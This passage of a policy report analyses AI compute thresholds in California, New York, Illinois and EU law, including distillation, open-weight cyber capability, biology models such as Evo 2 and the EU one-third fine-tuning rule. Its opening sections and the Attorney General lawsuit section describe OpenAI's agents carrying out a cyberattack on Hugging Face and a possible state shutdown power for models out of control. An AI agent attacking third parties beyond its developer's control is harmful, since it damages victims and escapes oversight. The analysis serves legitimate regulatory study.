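If the July attack had been reportable and the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the report would have been due on 4 August under the present deadline and on 22 July under a 48-hour limit. The longer list of incidents matters more than the deadline, because the present definition did not require OpenAI to report the attack at all. The new definition will also have to make clear when a developer has "discovered" an incident. Otherwise, a developer that investigates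 slowly could delay the start of the reporting period. OpenAI noticed irregular activity about two months before it identified the agents' role in the attack.

Other proposals revive parts of SB 1047. The state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed auditors would test whether developers met them during training, development and use. California already has two new laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers whose work they want. The report also suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, which would reduce that pressure.

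The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would remain in force while the developer challenged it in court. Officials could step in only if the developer was unable or unwilling to act, and they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would contain the danger. Developers would arrange in advance with cloud companies how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. As Al Bayan notes, the report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to switch off, which is a serious limit for open-weight models because anyone can copy them.

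Other proposals would require developers to disclose how much computing they devote to using AI to develop more powerful AI, and would let the state cap the practice. This would use compute to measure an activity inside a company, whereas the 10^26 threshold uses it to select models.

The summaries don't make clear which developers the new duties would cover. The Governor of California promises baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. The first version would cover models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and impose the fixed compliance costs that exemptions are supposed to spare small firms. The second could keep the current compute threshold. Lowering that threshold, for example to 10^25, is a separate proposal with its own costs.

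Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

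### New York and Illinois

Changing California's law would leave similar laws in New York and Illinois in place. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together, all of which combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They are also usually said to have the same compute and revenue tests.

Overlapping laws can fill each other's gaps, as EPA's rule did at West, Texas, when it covered ammonia that OSHA had exempted. Copied thresholds leave the same gap in each law, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls below the compute threshold in all three states. The incident definitions could differ more than the size tests, so an event like the attack on Hugging Face might be reportable in one state but not another. New York could not have required a report of the July attack, because its act was not yet in force.

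### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI the same week Newsom released the recommendations. According to CalMatters, the suit seeks to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks its agents carried out.

SB 53 is of limited use to him in such a claim. He can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to file a required document or report, makes a false statement the act prohibits or breaks its own safety framework, but losing control of an agent is not in itself a violation. The act leaves developers' other legal duties intact, however. A claim under general law could be brought against even a very small developer, and it would not depend on how much compute OpenAI had used or whether the damage had reached $1 billion. The court would have to decide what OpenAI did, what harm followed and whether the company is liable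 for it.

Lawsuits come only after the harm, and they work poorly against a firm that, like West Fertilizer, cannot pay. They also depend on somebody finding out what happened. Bonta could sue over the attack on Hugging Face because the company disclosed the break-in and OpenAI then published its part in it. If a developer does not have to report an incident and keeps quiet about it, and the victim cannot trace the attack, the Attorney General may never learn that he has a case.

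## Capable models trained with less compute

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these models were at the frontier of capability. If he is right, these models are not frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are. Anthropic would not have to publish a report when it released one of them, or tell California if it lost control of one. The company probably remains subject to the act, since McCandlish did not say this about every model.

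He gave no total for any single model and did not explain how Anthropic counts training compute. California's method adds reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to the main run, so a developer that left them out would get a lower figure. He also did not say whether any of the models fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Nobody outside the company has verified the claim. It helps Anthropic's campaign for a lower threshold, although a lower threshold would also put more of the company's own models under the law.

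Anthropic let METR review internal records and interview staff. METR concluded in a November report that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder to check. Regulators also have difficulty checking compute totals because the EU, American and British approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out.

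### Estimates for GPT-5 and other models

Outside estimates make McCandlish's claim plausible. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the training compute of well-known models and combines their results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows some of Epoch AI's figures.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
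| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Only Grok 4 is above California's threshold. Kimi K2.5 is below both that threshold and the EU's, but it scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly an eightieth of the compute. The scores have wide margins of error, and the estimate of Grok 4's compute is little more than a guess. Epoch thinks Grok 4 performs poorly for its size, so comparing the two understates how much compute a good model needs.

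GPT-5 is the stronger example because OpenAI had previously used much more compute for each new generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that, had this pattern continued, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for its main training run alone, ten times California's threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably used less than even its immediate predecessor.

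Epoch attributes the lower compute to a change in how developers divide it between two stages of training. Until about September 2024, they typically used a hundred times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, as on post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Then researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive by teaching models to reason at length before answering. On Epoch's rough figures, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data than the company had while competitors were overtaking it.

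Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was spending more on experiments. SB 53 counts only the training of the model itself, so a company can spend more on research and still produce a model below the threshold.

In September 2025 Epoch expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, so Epoch expected it to make up a large share of the total soon. It also thought OpenAI's next flagship would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. McCandlish's statement suggests that more than a year later, most models at Anthropic had still not passed 10^26 operations.

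### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given number of operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes it from the price of hardware. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a model to 93% accuracy on a standard image classification test every nine months. The cost of reaching that accuracy fell even faster, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, because chips also became cheaper. Cheaper chips allow more developers to train models of a given size, but it is better algorithms that increase what a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP can do.

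If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a result that first took C₀ operations takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after *t* years. The table starts from a result that took 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

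The top and bottom rows show the two ends of the range of published estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, so he has reason to worry about the upper end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the yearly fall in training costs at "maybe ~4x" in January 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. His figure is for money, so it includes savings from cheaper hardware. If the price performance of chips doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report, hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year and algorithms for the remaining 2.8.

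Epoch's index gives a rough lower bound on how fast training efficiency has improved. DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 scored 16 points higher than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the training compute. Matching GPT-4 should have taken even less, so efficiency must have at least doubled each year over the 26 months between them. However, R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from inference compute, which training totals exclude.

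The estimates differ partly because they depend on the test used. The same change to a model can cut the compute needed by a factor of a few on science questions and by a factor of hundreds on mathematics. Some inventions also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a rate measured among the largest models may be too high for the rest. Progress is also uneven. The reasoning methods of 2024 saved far more compute than most improvements, so an average across that year may not hold for the next.

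Even if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls only threefold a year, the threshold soon stops corresponding to the danger lawmakers had in mind. If a model first acquires a dangerous skill at 10^27 FLOP, California's law covers it. About two years later, a developer could train an equally skilled model just below 10^26 FLOP, and after another two years just below 10^25, with each developer complying fully with the law.

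### Distillation

A developer can also use compute that someone else has paid for. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model, called the student, on the answers. The student acquires part of the stronger model's ability without the developer having to repeat the work that produced it.

The compute savings can be large for a single skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, a process that takes only about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with 97% for R1, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1.

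By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. On that basis, distillation used about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, in addition to the original training of the Qwen model. Training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly five thousand times as much as the distillation. If the distilled model's total excludes R1's training, it omits most of the compute behind the model's new skills.

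California's law does not mention distillation. A recital of the EU AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data toward training compute, which would cover producing the teacher's answers. But generating text takes little compute, about two operations per active parameter for each token. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating 4 billion tokens would add only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. To make a real difference, a law would have to count the teacher's own training, and it would then cover many small models whose developers had used a little AI-written text.

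The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. That would buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, so the clause would not have covered a run like the one that used R1. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's and may have removed the clause.

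Distillation helps less across a broad range of skills. Epoch's essay offers a guess, based on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several times over, but not tenfold. The smallest Qwen student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 34% on the science questions. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and learning to reason in many different settings usually takes much trial and error that a student cannot copy. These limits are less reassuring about someone who wants a single dangerous skill than about someone building a rival to the best general models, because distillation saves the most compute on narrow skills.

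Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is probably widespread. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way. A company can limit distillation by restricting access to its best models, but it then loses customers.

### How far open-weight models lag

Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can't withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards. These models also tend to fall below the compute thresholds. Epoch's estimates of training compute for eight of them, released between May 2025 and January 2026 by Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai, range from 4.0 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. All eight estimates are below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and far below California's threshold.

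Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its general index by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier figure was three months. These averages may be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. If that applied fully to Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance and make the gap look wider than it is.

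The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking skill. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the best closed models from February at every difficulty level. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

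AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. Refusals had little effect because the testers asked again when V4-Pro declined a task.

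The result has other limits. AISI tested only two open-weight models and made no special effort to bring out their full abilities, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also compared the open-weight models only with closed models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had recorded. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly.

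Later and independent measurements are broadly similar. Lyptus Research measured a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. Amodei had estimated in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those were not necessarily tests of hacking, so his estimate may still have been sound.

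Models that trail the field can still do damage. In late October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Epoch's list gives no compute estimate for GLM-5.3, so this is evidence of what freely available models can do, but it does not prove that models below a particular threshold are dangerous. Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.7, from December 2025, was trained with about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

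### Small models and ordinary crime

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, argues that policy has neglected much smaller systems. Puri calls a model "low-compute" if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters. That limit reflects how easily somebody can run the model, and only indirectly how much compute it took to train. But by the six-operations rule, a model of that size would pass 10^25 FLOP only if its developer trained it on more than about 55 trillion tokens.

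The first part of the paper uses test results for over 5,000 open models. Over one year, the model size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold. The best of these models scored 52%, so this describes progress in the middle of the range more than at the top. Puri acknowledges that developers may also have tuned their models to the tests.

The second part estimates how much computing power a criminal would need. Puri took past cases, including automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum and an email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars, and broke each into pieces of text, images and audio. He measured the computing power needed to generate such pieces on an older Nvidia chip and varied the assumptions in repeated simulations. Nearly all the campaigns would run on consumer-grade equipment. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand,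 would meet even the highest estimates.

Nobody ran the campaigns, and Puri concedes that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size would succeed at them. Some experiments he cites suggest they could. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The original DeepNude app, which produced fake nude images of real women, was based on a small image model, and copies of it still contribute to sexual extortion.

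These harms mostly add up from many small incidents. A single fraud falls far below California's harm threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but thousands of criminals can run similar frauds. Puri found that ordinary work such as training a recommendation system takes more computing than these campaigns do, so a compute threshold set at any level would work poorly against them.

### Whether new dangers still appear first in the largest runs

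Pilz and colleagues accept that efficiency spreads dangerous abilities to more developers, which they call the access effect. But the same improvements also have a performance effect, which lets everybody achieve more with the compute they already have. If a dangerous ability emerges at a certain level of performance, the developer that invests most gets there first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and eventually by an individual training a model at home. By then the largest investor has moved on to something more powerful. New dangers should therefore tend to appear first at the companies that spend most, where governments can require tests and get some warning of what is about to spread.

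Their paper uses a simple model and does not test it empirically. It first assumes that each developer's investment stays constant and that all developers benefit equally from new methods. Relaxing those assumptions strengthens the conclusion, since the largest companies have been raising their spending fastest and now keep many of their discoveries secret. AISI's results also fit the conclusion, because the biggest jumps in hacking ability came from closed models made by Anthropic and OpenAI.

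McCandlish's statement is consistent with all of this, since Anthropic is one of the largest investors and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about a particular number of operations. But it undermines their argument as a defense of a 10^26 threshold. A developer that becomes more efficient can train a better model with the same compute, or it can train an equally good or somewhat better one with less and use the rest for experiments or for serving customers. OpenAI seems to have done the latter with GPT-5. A new danger could then appear first at a very large company, as predicted, but in a model that California's law does not cover.

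It is unknown how often frontier models have fallen below the threshold. McCandlish said that some of the models below it were at the frontier, but the most dangerous one may have been above it. AISI singled out Mythos Preview for its jump in hacking ability. If Anthropic trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold worked as a first filter where it mattered most. If Anthropic used less, the threshold missed the kind of model its defenders expect it to catch. Only Anthropic can settle this, by publishing the total training compute for each model.

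Pilz and colleagues also allow that some tasks may have a performance ceiling. Once a model is good enough for such a task, further improvement adds little, and smaller developers catch up. The frauds Puri describes may be tasks like this, since an email only has to fool its recipient.

Even when the largest developers reach a capability first, their lead helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. Software companies can use the best models to find and repair flaws before weaker models exploit them, although the Firefox attacks show that a published repair may leave little time before an attack. Defense could be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

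## Specialised biology models below the general lines

Models that work with DNA, RNA or proteins have always been far below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, whereas language models drop below it when their developers find ways to train them with less compute. Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, reports training compute of 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP for the small share of models that have an estimate. Universities build most of these models, and the largest training runs use about a hundredth of the compute of a leading language model.

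### What the models do

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Many biology models learn in a similar way from strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of a molecule, such as the four nucleotides of DNA or the twenty amino acids of proteins. After training, such a model can estimate how plausible a sequence is. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a mutation that the model rates as implausible is often damaging. The model can also propose new sequences.

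Other models predict the shape a protein folds into or how strongly a molecule binds to it. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that researchers often adapt a model built for one task to another. For example, AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein shapes, became the basis of a tool for predicting which mutations disrupt human proteins.

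The usual worry about chatbots is that they could help untrained people do what experts can already do. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy, argues that some biology tools could instead extend what experts can do and make deadlier attacks possible. The paper also says it is an open question whether compute is a good proxy for these tools' capability and risk.

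### Evo 2

The Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2, one of the largest biology models, in February 2025. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. The model has 40 billion parameters and can take in a million nucleotides at once. It can estimate whether a mutation in a gene linked to breast cancer is harmful, and it has generated sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome.

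By the rule of six operations per parameter for each token, with one nucleotide per token, the training compute was roughly

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a little over a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a forty-fifth of California's 10^26. The rule is only approximate for Evo 2, which does not use the standard language model design, but even twice the compute would be below both thresholds.

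Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi, out of Evo 2's training data. They did this because they planned to publish the model and did not want to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. Their tests suggest that the exclusion worked. Evo 2 predicts the genomes of these viruses poorly, and its scores for proteins from human viruses do not correlate with how well the proteins function in experiments. When the researchers tried to make the model produce such proteins, the results were close to random.

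This protection depends on nobody retraining the model, but the team published the model's parameters, code and training data. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may get round the exclusion. The exclusion was also voluntary. Brian Hie, one of the developers, told The New York Times (2026) that they "just wanted to be extra careful". In the same article, the biosecurity researcher Moritz Hanke praised the precaution and said developers get no guidance on what they should do.

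### Too little compute and too little generality

Evo 2 would probably remain outside the main AI laws even if its developers had used fifty times as much compute, because those laws apply to general models. California's SB 53 covers only a "foundation model", which it defines as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model must show significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In the European Commission's guidelines, the criteria are more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Evo 2 used about 22 times that much compute, but it generates DNA sequences rather than language, images or video.

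A lawyer could argue that Evo 2 is general enough to be covered, since Brixi and colleagues call it a "biological foundation model" and stress its range of uses. But those uses are all in biology, and scientists' use of the term does not decide its meaning in a statute. The argument looks more promising in California than in the EU, where the guidelines count against it.

To cover specialised biology models, a legislature would have to change both the compute threshold and the definition of a foundation model. If California lowered its threshold to 10^24 FLOP, Evo 2 would pass the compute test but might still not count as a foundation model. Evo 2 would also remain far below the threshold if California extended the definition to biology models but kept 10^26 FLOP. Even with both changes, a developer with $500 million or less in yearly revenue would not have to write a safety framework.

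Peppin (2025) points out that the EU AI Act addresses biological danger in the context of the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute, but this power covers only general-purpose models. The Act also exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. A chatbot that can discuss virology may therefore face more duties than a model designed to work on genomes.

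### The revoked American threshold of 10^23

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was an exception while it was in force. Its text in the Federal Register set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to include in their reports to the federal government the results of any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop or obtain. The thresholds were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace them with more considered criteria.

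In early 2024, Epoch AI compared nearly a hundred existing models with the lower threshold and found that only xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations, clearly exceeded it. Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company developed the model, so the American government would have had trouble making them report. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Training compute for biology models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, which suggested that the rule would soon cover many more. Villalobos and Atanasov later found, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, that growth had slowed after 2021.

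Evo 2 used about 22 times the compute of the order's reporting threshold for biology models. It might still have been exempt, because the order required only "companies" to report models, and the Arc Institute is a non-profit research organisation. The order's reporting rule for large computing clusters covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". If officials had read the narrower wording literally, they would have exempted the universities that build most biology models.

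The word "primarily" left another gap, because a general model could train on every protein sequence in the main public databases and stay below 10^26 FLOP without being "primarily" biological. Epoch AI estimated that these databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. If each had 200 amino acids and each amino acid were one token, they would total 1.4 trillion tokens. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, so the proteins would make up about a seventh of its training data. Epoch AI gives a smaller real example, Galactica, a language model for science that used more than 10^23 operations and included biological databases in its training text.

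AGORA lists the order as defunct, and neither Congress nor California has adopted an equivalent of the order's biological threshold. The EU uses the same figure, 10^23, but for a purpose unrelated to biology. In the summer of 2026 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's biomedical research, introduced a policy for stopping high-risk research, according to The New York Times. The policy bars certain experiments rather than requiring developers to test their models.

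### Surveys of models and safeguards

For its 2026 survey, Epoch AI searched three academic databases and got about 34,000 results. Language models filtered the results and extracted details from the remaining papers. The final list has 1,196 models released since September 2024, including leading general language models relevant to biology. Staff reviewed 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry that recorded a safeguard, such as removing dangerous data from the training set or restricting who can use the model.

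Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment from before release. Among the leading language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the specialised models, which works out to about 17 of nearly 1,200. Developers had published the parameters of 23% of all the models and the code needed to run 58%.

The true share with safeguards may be somewhat higher. Some developers may have taken precautions without describing them in a paper, and nobody manually checked the entries that listed no safeguards, except those for the 72 notable models. But Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work, and it warns that users can easily remove some of them from models with published parameters. Many of the models do harmless things, so the lack of a safeguard is often no cause for concern. In their earlier review of more than 360 models, Villalobos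 and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3%, though more often in the most capable ones.

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the tools that matter. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that they found 1,131 tools, developed across 76 countries, and chose 57 of the most advanced to assess. They scored these on capabilities relevant to misuse and on how mature and available each tool was. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 were rated "Red", the level of highest concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case assessment. Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

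The 13 red tools are 23% of the 57 assessed, but the researchers picked tools at the frontier, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. More than 60% of the red tools are open source, which may have raised some of their scores because the assessment included availability. Most of the tools had appeared within the 18 months before the research, so RAND is building a public observatory to keep the ratings up to date.

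Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute and open data. Even a threshold designed for biology might therefore select the wrong tools. Epoch AI has found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as more specialised biology models, so a threshold between the two would mostly separate one type of model from the other.

Training data may be a better guide to danger than compute. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does. Adding the excluded viruses to Evo 2's training data would probably have changed its compute total very little, but could have made the model much more dangerous. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed overseeing two narrow groups: biology models trained with very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, and models trained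 with less compute on especially sensitive data.

### Expertise, laboratory work and missing evidence

Sceptics point out that a DNA sequence on a computer cannot infect anybody. Someone has to turn it into physical DNA, assemble it correctly and test it. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, from the vaccine alliance Gavi, describes each of these stages as a chance to reduce the risk, for instance by screening DNA orders. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that Evo 2's developers also say making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive.

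*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an earlier version of Peppin's paper, concluded that research on the subject was immature and often speculative, and that the language models and biology tools of the time posed no immediate risk. No one is yet publicly known to have used a biology model to cause harm.

Part of this case has since weakened. In April 2025, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* objected that nobody had made any of Evo 2's generated genomes in a laboratory. Researchers have since used generative models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and Zakaria reports that some of the viruses worked. Designing viruses that infect people is a different and harder problem, and Evo 2's training data excluded those viruses.

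The need for expertise reduces the number of people who could misuse these tools, but it offers less protection against a skilled group with a laboratory, the kind of user GovAI's argument concerns. The expertise barrier may also be falling, though the laboratory work remains. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that AI coding agents have made computational biology more accessible. A researcher can describe a goal in general terms, and the agent writes the code and operates the specialised tools. The report adds that the agents' safeguards often block legitimate work too. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, treats the combination of agents and biological tools as a risk in its own right.

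The absence of known attacks is weak evidence about a rare event, since a single dangerous tool could account for most of the residual risk. But the surveys do not show that such a tool exists. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, an essay from 2026, points out that a catalogue can record a model's size, availability and safeguards without showing what people can do with it. The essay found little published work that measures this directly, and the one randomised trial of AI help for laboratory novices tested language models. There is therefore much stronger evidence that compute thresholds would miss a dangerous biology model than that anyone has built one.

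## Fine-tuned models under the EU's one-third rule

Evo 2's developers kept dangerous viruses out of its training data, but they warned that further training might undo the precaution. Anyone can retrain a published model, and some companies let customers fine-tune models the company hosts. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who is responsible for a model that one party trained and another altered.

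The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act's preamble mentions that people may fine-tune such models into new ones, but the Act doesn't specify when someone who does so becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. The guidelines are not binding law, but the Commission is the only body that enforces these duties, and it intends to follow them.

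### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another party's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, the one-third threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute, which is common, would use 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 33 times less than the threshold. Someone could use 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify this model without becoming a provider, although the Act presumes that a new model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk.

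The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a third of the original compute corresponds to about a third of the original data. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion more to cross the threshold.

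A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it has to use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

| Original training compute (FLOP) | One third | Fixed line if the original figure is unknown | Fine-tuning at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25, with systemic risk | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 |
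| 5 × 10^24, without systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^22 |

The second row is roughly the size of the leading open-weight models for which Epoch has estimates. Fine-tuning such a model with 1% of its training compute would cross the fixed line but be far below one third of that compute. A developer that publishes its training total can therefore free modifiers from duties they would have if the total were secret. Modifiers of well-known models can often use outside estimates, but under the guidelines, figures should be accurate to within 30%, and many outside estimates may not be that accurate.

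An earlier draft of the guidelines set a much stricter threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model, according to *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The 1% fine-tuning in the first row would have exceeded that threshold by a factor of 200.

The one-third figure is officially only an indicator, so a modifier who used very little compute but greatly increased a model's systemic risk would seem to meet the underlying test for becoming a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on this answer would have a reasonable defence.

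The one-third rule can also miss training split among several companies. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The second company has used 31% as much compute as the first, so by the indicator it is not a provider, and the first company does not have to count the second's work as part of its own model. Yet the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have created a presumption of systemic risk if one company had done all the training. The same could happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30%, and the guidelines have no rule for adding their contributions together.

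### How the duties divide

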